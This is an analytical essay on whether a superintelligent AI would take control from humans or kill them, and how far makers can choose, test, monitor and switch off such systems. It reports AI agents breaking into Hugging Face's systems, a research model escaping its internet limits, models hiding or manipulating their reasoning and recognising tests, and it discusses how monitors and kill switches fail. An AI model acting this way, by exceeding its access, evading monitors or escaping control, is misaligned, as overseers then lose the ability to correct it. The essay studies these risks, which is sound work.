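Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. In the time it takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5, so Sylvania gives up fewer buns for each hot dog it makes. Suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each country ends up with the 30 buns and 30 hot dogs it wanted, and works fewer hours than it would without trading. This is called comparative advantage, and it holds however large the gap in ability is.

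Ricardo's result does not guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. Suppose a person's work is worth 10 units a year to an AI, and the land and energy that keep the person alive would be worth 50 units if the AI used them itself. Trading with the person is better for the AI than ignoring them, but taking the land and energy is better still. The result doesn't cover that option because it only compares trade with no trade between parties who keep what they own.

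Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which could still pull ploughs after tractors arrived. There was presumably some wage low enough to make them worth hiring, but it no longer covered their feed. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about 3 million by 1960. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares notes that horses are still around after they stopped being useful because some people like them. He argues that an AI would trade with humans only until it could turn their matter into a better trading partner.

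Horses owned nothing, though, and couldn't organise, sue or fight. Matthew Barnett, a critic of Yudkowsky's essay, argued that people would fight hard against anyone who tried to take them apart, so an AI would have to weigh what it would lose in that fight before choosing robbery over trade. A defender of the essay replied that Yudkowsky expects an AI to develop technology that makes robbery easy, at a time when no other AI is both worth trading with and concerned about humans.

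Their disagreement is about how power would be distributed. If many AIs of similar strength traded, each would want laws that protected it from robbery, and humans might benefit from those laws. But the AIs could write laws that protected only themselves, as European colonists often did when they took land from Native Americans. Even formal rights might not be enough to protect humans. Another reader asked how a society could respect the property rights of dogs, since nobody could be sure that a dog had understood a contract and had not been cheated.

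### Caring a little

Christiano thinks the debate should be about small amounts of care for humans. He guesses that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. The fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth falls within that range. Because the gain is so small, even a very weak preference for or against humans would affect the AI's decision more than the resources would.

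Christiano has some reason to expect a weak preference in favour of humans. People kill cows to get something they want, but they would not kill them for arbitrarily small gains. He thinks that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on respecting the wishes of any weaker agents that exist. The money people have spent on gorillas supports his view. The treatment of farm animals is less reassuring, because it shows that slight care gives little protection when the gain from overriding it is substantial.

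Soares accepts that existing humans might have an enjoyable future if an AI spent even a trillionth of its resources on giving them what they wanted, in precisely the right way. He doubts that an AI's care would take that form. In the discussion of his post *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he considers paying $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish. He might do it, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become creatures that understood friendship, because that would fit better with his other values. Similarly, an AI that cared slightly about humans might prefer to spend that trillionth on something it liked better than humans as they are.

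His other example is the dog. People cared about wolves a little, but they cared more about something slightly different and bred wolves until they got it. Likewise, a positive w in the formula above protects people only if the AI measures H roughly as they would.

Christiano agrees that an AI might care about humans in ways that conflict with what they want. He denies only that it would be so indifferent that it would decide their fate on the basis of trivial gains. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, partly because very fast industrial growth could wreck the human habitat.

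Christiano is right that exact indifference is an unusually precise condition. A system trained on human writing might easily pick up some concern for humans, though nobody yet knows how much of it would last as the system changed. Soares is also right that a system with some care for humans could still bring about many outcomes that people would hate.

### Gentler ways to deal with a threat

A critique of MIRI's article *The Problem* disputes the third mechanism. The critic points out that humans don't exterminate everything that could hurt them. They develop vaccines, build fences and sign treaties. The critic argues that a superintelligence could surely find better ways to make people harmless, such as containing them or limiting a few of their abilities, and asks why it would destroy something as rare and complex as humanity to obtain common materials.

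Vaccines are a poor example, because people used them to exterminate smallpox as soon as they could. People live with most other diseases because they can't get rid of them. Treaties mainly restrain parties that can still hurt each other, and a superintelligence might have little to fear from humans. Fences are the best of the three examples, since people do fence in dangerous animals they could easily shoot. But they usually do so because they value the animals. Where nobody valued the animals, as with wolves in Britain, people hunted them to extinction.

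An indifferent agent would choose whichever method of dealing with humans involved the least effort and risk. Containing eight billion people would take continuous effort, while killing them would take a single effort that might fail, and it isn't obvious which the agent would prefer. The critic has shown that killing is not the only option, but containment that kept people from ever threatening an AI would also keep them from ever regaining control.

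### Chimpanzees in the forest

In an interview that the writer Walter Isaacson broadcast in October 2026, Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, said that humans could hardly expect to control digital intelligence once there was a million times as much of it as biological intelligence. But he thought, according to ifeng's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), that it might have little interest in ruling them, just as people generally don't interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. In Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), the chimpanzees are in a nature reserve, and people watch them from a distance.

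A forest reserve exists because some people cared enough to stop others from using the land. Outside reserves, chimpanzees have lost much of their forest to people who had no interest in ruling them. Musk himself once used apes to make the opposite point, saying in Axios' *Elon Musk: Humans must merge with machines* that humans pushed other primates into very small habitats after becoming much smarter than them, which is why so few mountain gorillas are left.

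His two remarks are compatible, since people can have no wish to control an animal and still take nearly all its land. In premise 5, indifference means lack of interest, so lack of interest can't also protect humans from it. Musk puts more weight on curiosity, and hopes that an AI curious about the universe would want to see humanity develop. That would be a form of care, but a curious AI might be satisfied with a small population to study.

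### Extinction and disempowerment

An AI could take control of the future without killing anyone. If premises 2 to 4 are true, they lead to humanity's disempowerment, the lasting loss of its ability to decide its own future. The AI would drive humanity extinct only if sparing people meant giving something up and it cared too little about them to do so. The critic of *The Problem* expects a superintelligence to preserve some human populations, but still expects human supremacy to end.

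Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover. If a takeover would kill billions of people 99 per cent of the time, the chance of those deaths is 9.9 per cent. With Christiano's figure of 50 per cent, it is 5 per cent. The chance of disempowerment is 10 per cent in both cases. The arguments about sunlight, trade and slight care can therefore make a large difference to how many people would die, but not to whether humans would still be in charge.

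*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers when AIs that had taken over would also cause mass death. This could happen if several AIs were in an industrial race they couldn't agree to slow down, and any AI that protected humans would lose a substantial part of its resources. It could also happen if an AI made a mistake. Impatience could also make an AI unwilling to wait for cleaner ways to grow, but most kinds of impatience would make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would gain less from a victory that took years and might prefer to make a deal with people.

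Life after disempowerment might be pleasant. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that people could keep great freedom in their private lives while human choices no longer affected civilisation's direction. They would then be like gorillas in a well-guarded reserve. Bwindi's gorilla population is growing but its forest is not, according to ABC News' *Ugandans plant trees near national park to keep people out* (2026), and only people can decide whether to give the gorillas more land.

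## Whether it matters that humans build the AI

People who build AI can design it, choose what it will want, and test a few early systems before releasing the rest, whereas gorillas did none of this with humans. Carlsmith considers this a more important weakness of the animal comparison than the case of the chimpanzees and the mice. He writes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolutionary process that produced humans, while people will control many parts of the process that produces new intelligent agents. He adds that whether this control will be enough is a further question.

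The objection leaves premise 2 alone. Even if control tends to pass to the most intelligent agent, makers might build an agent that doesn't want control, or keep it where it can't get any. They have four advantages that gorillas lacked:

- They choose how to train the system, and so have some influence over its goals.
- They can inspect and test it before release.
- They own the computers it runs on and the power supply.
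- They can decide not to build it.

Each advantage could make up for the failure of another. Suppose that a new system has bad goals in one case out of ten, that tests miss bad goals one time in ten, and that attempts to switch the system off fail one time in ten. If these failures are unrelated, all three occur in one case out of 1,000. But a system that can fool the tests may also be able to avoid being switched off. If one in 20 systems with bad goals can always do both, and the failures remain unrelated for the rest, the chance of all three failures rises to 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 6 in 1,000.

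Linked failures are less of a problem with ordinary technology. Carlsmith points out that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. An agent with the wrong objective might work against every safeguard at once.

### Choosing what a machine wants

The best-known argument that makers can't reliably choose an AI's goals compares training with evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares use it in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Natural selection favoured genes that led to more surviving descendants, but it produced people who mainly want things other than spreading their genes, such as sweet food and sex. Pursuing these things usually led to descendants in the conditions of the time. People have since invented ways to satisfy the same wants without the benefit to their genes, such as sweetening drinks with sucralose, which provides almost no energy, and using contraception.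 Many of them know what natural selection favoured, but knowing this does not make them want it.

AI training also selects for results. A program repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside a model so that the model's outputs score better. Any inner tendency that earns good scores can survive, including one the makers never intended. The gap between that tendency and what the makers intended may stay hidden until the model has options it lacked in training, just as our ancestors lacked contraception. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that makers should not expect an AI to want what they trained it to do.

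Critics reply that training is far more directed than evolution. A human life gives natural selection roughly one result, the number of surviving descendants, and a generation takes about 25 years. Trainers can score every answer, study a failure, write new examples that address it and retrain the model within days. The AI researcher Quintin Pope added in 2023 that evolution shaped human values only indirectly. Genes set up the brain's learning machinery and basic rewards, and each person's values then develop through experience. AI training, he argued, directly changes the connections that produce a model's behaviour.

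Animal breeding may therefore be a better comparison. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding foxes, allowing only the tamest in each generation to reproduce. Within about six generations, some pups whimpered for attention and licked people's hands. So selection by someone with a definite aim can change an animal's temperament quite quickly. But Belyaev could test a fox by reaching into its cage, and the foxes didn't know that their reactions would decide whether they bred, whereas a machine that understood the test could act tame.

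Human desires also match what evolution selected for more closely than the evolution argument implies. Most people still want children, and most parents care about them deeply. A trained AI might likewise have many of the goals its makers intended. Whether that would be enough depends on what the AI would do where its goals differed, and on how much power it had.

### Grown more than designed

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts part of the comparison. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed", nearly the same phrase that Yudkowsky and Soares use. Training produces a model by repeating a simple adjustment an enormous number of times. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but can't fully describe how the whole model works. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments whose results sometimes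 surprise the people who run them.

Pachocki separates two aims of alignment. Goal alignment means a system tries to do the task it has been given. Value alignment means it holds general principles and acts on them even when instructions conflict or the situation is new. Developers have two main ways to pursue either aim, and he gives a weakness of each.

In the first, the makers write down how a model should behave, and another AI usually grades the model's actions against that description. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations come up in training. Pachocki gives the example of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that plainly went against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

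The second method relies on what a model has already learned from human writing. Developers add texts that show good conduct, or steer the model towards the part of its knowledge in which characters behave well. This method can fail when the model later trains on very hard tasks, because the model can learn to distort good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in the security incidents involving another company's model, and Anthropic's finding of biased reasoning in Mythos 5 fits his description.

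The Hugging Face case supports both sides of the argument about evolution. Directed training instilled a particular limit, which held while the agents were breaking others, but it did not produce a general respect for limits. Pachocki reports real progress since then and considers GPT-6 Astra much better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's unauthorised attacks in AISI's simulations count against that view.

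Developers can influence an AI's goals far more than gorillas could influence human goals, but they can't yet specify those goals the way an engineer specifies the width of a bolt. That makes it important to find out what goals a system has ended up with.

### Testing before release

Testing can rule out frequent failures more easily than rare ones. If a system fails with probability *p* in each test, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives *p* ≈ 3/n. A company that ran 3,000 tests without a single harmful act could therefore be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. If customers then gave the system a million tasks a day, that rate would allow up to 1,000 harmful acts daily. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves in use as it did in the tests, but an AI may recognise a test and behave differently.

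Reading a model's reasoning could help with this problem. Many models write out steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. OpenAI has tried not to reward or punish the content of these steps, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki calls this approach the company's main bet for checking alignment, and reports that it is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down.

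The most detailed public attempt to show that existing systems are safe is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anthropic argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to a commentary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its automated filters that it had not noticed at the time.

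In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR in October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker to them than the public evidence did.

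This reason for agreeing matters a great deal to the designer objection. If the systems were safe because their makers had chosen their goals well or could catch any misconduct, more capable successors might be safe too. But safety that comes from limited ability lasts only as long as the limits do. At the growth rate METR has measured, the length of task that AI agents can complete would have increased about two and a half times between July and early December.

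Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. METR later had much wider access to study a separate question, how much AI is speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have passed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers can't check much of this themselves. As METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

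Outside checks can still find things that a company misses. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models' work for cases of a model breaking into real systems, and found three. While collecting records to share with METR, it discovered a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan of 481 million records flagged 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those and found no further case as serious. No human staff could read so many records, so the company has to rely on one of its models to check the conduct of others.

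OpenAI now wants safety documentation to be a condition for continuing any advanced training run that rewards models for results. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it bases this proposal on the practice in industries such as aviation, where a firm must present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. OpenAI admits that such arguments are harder to make rigorous for AI because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

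### Switching it off

Developers can stop a system that runs on their own computers, and OpenAI did so twice on a large scale in 2026. In August, after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run of this type remained on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller runs.

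It also described a new system for catching misconduct. Detectors continuously monitor a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covers.

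On 20 September, soon after the new arrangements were in place, a research model in a restricted training environment got around the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and human reviewers responded three minutes later, but took about two and a half hours to end the job. *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) attributes part of the trouble to a failed kill switch. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the improvements OpenAI made after the first incident had not been enough.

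By November the company had changed the system again. Under the new rules in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training runs have no live internet connection. If a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the training run stops automatically, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Staff can also order a halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

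That is more than 250 times as fast as two and a half hours. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. In September, 18 minutes passed before reviewers stepped in, so a faster switch is of limited use unless detection also improves.

These episodes are good evidence that makers have a kind of control gorillas never had. OpenAI shut down its most valuable projects when it chose to, and no machine prevented it. But those systems ran on the company's own hardware, and their plans did not depend on surviving a shutdown. Once a maker has published the files needed to run a model, nobody can recall it, because copies may be on thousands of other people's computers. An owner who has come to depend on a system may also be unable to shut it down.

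### Mothers, dogs and advisers

Perhaps humans could stay in charge of a more intelligent machine without outwitting it. Hinton proposed one way at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025. CNN reported that he expected attempts to keep AI submissive to fail, because AI would be much smarter than people and would find ways around such controls. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby and its mother. He suggested giving AI "maternal instincts", so that it would care about people even after it became far more powerful than them. He didn't know how to do this technically, but he thought most such AIs would not want to remove the instinct, because they would not want people to die.

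A baby doesn't control its mother in the sense used here, because if she ignores its crying, it has no other way to make her respond. It gets what it needs because she cares about it.

| Less intelligent or less expert party | Other party | What the first can do if the other refuses | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Baby** | mother | cry | her care, or that of other adults |
| **Dog** | owner | whine, bite or run away | the owner's care, and laws that humans made |
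| **Ruler** | expert adviser | dismiss the adviser and appoint another | other people's obedience to the ruler |

Dogs live well in many homes. They get food, shelter and medical treatment, and can often persuade their owners to take them for a walk. But owners decide where a dog lives, whether it breeds and, in many cases, when it dies. Shelters kill healthy dogs that nobody wants. Like the baby, a dog depends on care, and that care varies from owner to owner.

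Only the ruler has control, even when an adviser knows more. A president who knows no physics can dismiss a physicist and ask another for advice, because soldiers and officials obey the president. But to keep that control, the ruler has to be able to judge results, get a second opinion from someone with different interests, and rely on people who don't take orders from the adviser. If all the advisers were copies of one AI, asking a second would add little.

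Rulers lose control when advisers take over these supports. The Merovingian kings of the Franks left more and more of the governing to officials called mayors of the palace, who came to command the army and manage the royal lands. In 751 one of these mayors, Pepin the Short, deposed the king and took the crown. Nothing suggests that Pepin won because he was cleverer. By then the king still had his title, but people no longer obeyed him. A government that let AI run its army and administration would give up the same supports.

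Hinton's proposal therefore offers humans a caring superior, and critics objected to that. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, speaking at the same conference, said the proposal framed the problem the wrong way and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. A mother overrules her baby about bedtime and vaccinations for its own good, but babies grow up and start to make their own decisions, while humans might never catch up with a superintelligence. LeCun supported a version that would keep people in charge, with machines built to obey humans and feel empathy for them.

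A second difficulty is that the instinct might not stay attached to humans. Maternal care evolved because mothers who neglected their young left fewer descendants. It shows that evolution can instill a strong concern for someone else, which somewhat weakens the pessimistic comparison with contraception. But parental instincts respond to signals, and something other than the parent's young can send them. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed the warbler's eggs out of the nest and grown much bigger than the warbler. An AI with an imperfect copy of the maternal instinct might find something it would rather look after than people.

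If makers got the instinct right, the AI's wish to keep it would be a great advantage, but the same wish would make a badly copied instinct hard to correct. Makers would have to get it nearly right before the AI became powerful enough to resist changes, so the proposal again depends on training and testing.

### The option not to build

Declining to build a superintelligence is the only safeguard whose strength doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine would be. Gorillas had no such option, since they could not have prevented humans from evolving. But humanity doesn't make this decision collectively. Any company or government with the means could build the machine, even if all the others declined. If ten organisations could build it and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent.

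The companies' conduct in 2026 shows how hard it is for them to hold back together. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic maintained that it didn't need to pause its own most capable models if it followed its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the complaint that Anthropic had dropped its earlier commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility and argued that a careful company has more influence on the others if it is among the leaders. He may be right, but every company could give the same reason to keep going.

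Pachocki also argues for continuing because people will need powerful and aligned AI to defend them as AI systems get better at breaking into computers. He considers this the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but denies that it justifies racing regardless of the risks. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He wants slowdowns to become common until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

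In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 30 November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal, described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026). Companies would agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would move to a higher limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

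Such a limit needs a way to measure ability, and the two men adopted a suggestion from Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the words that actually come next, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and tends to improve smoothly as companies train larger models on more text, so it could show when a company is approaching a limit. A limit on perplexity would also restrain the growth of what models can do without written reasoning. Pachocki links these abilities to the first stage of training, and they make models harder to monitor.

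A model that predicts text well isn't necessarily powerful. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, found in 2022 that language models were already better than people at guessing the next word, though those models could do very little on their own. A limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would therefore require an estimate of which scores go with dangerous abilities.

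Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. He also thought that companies could easily manipulate it. For example, a company could make its model report only nine-tenths of the probability it gave each correct word and spread the rest over other words. This would raise a perplexity of 8 to about 8.9, making the model look less capable without reducing its ability.

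Kaplan's other objection is that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards success at tasks. This training can make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of text, so companies could still use it under the limit. By Pachocki's own account, intensive training of this kind can teach a model to compromise its good intentions to reach a goal.
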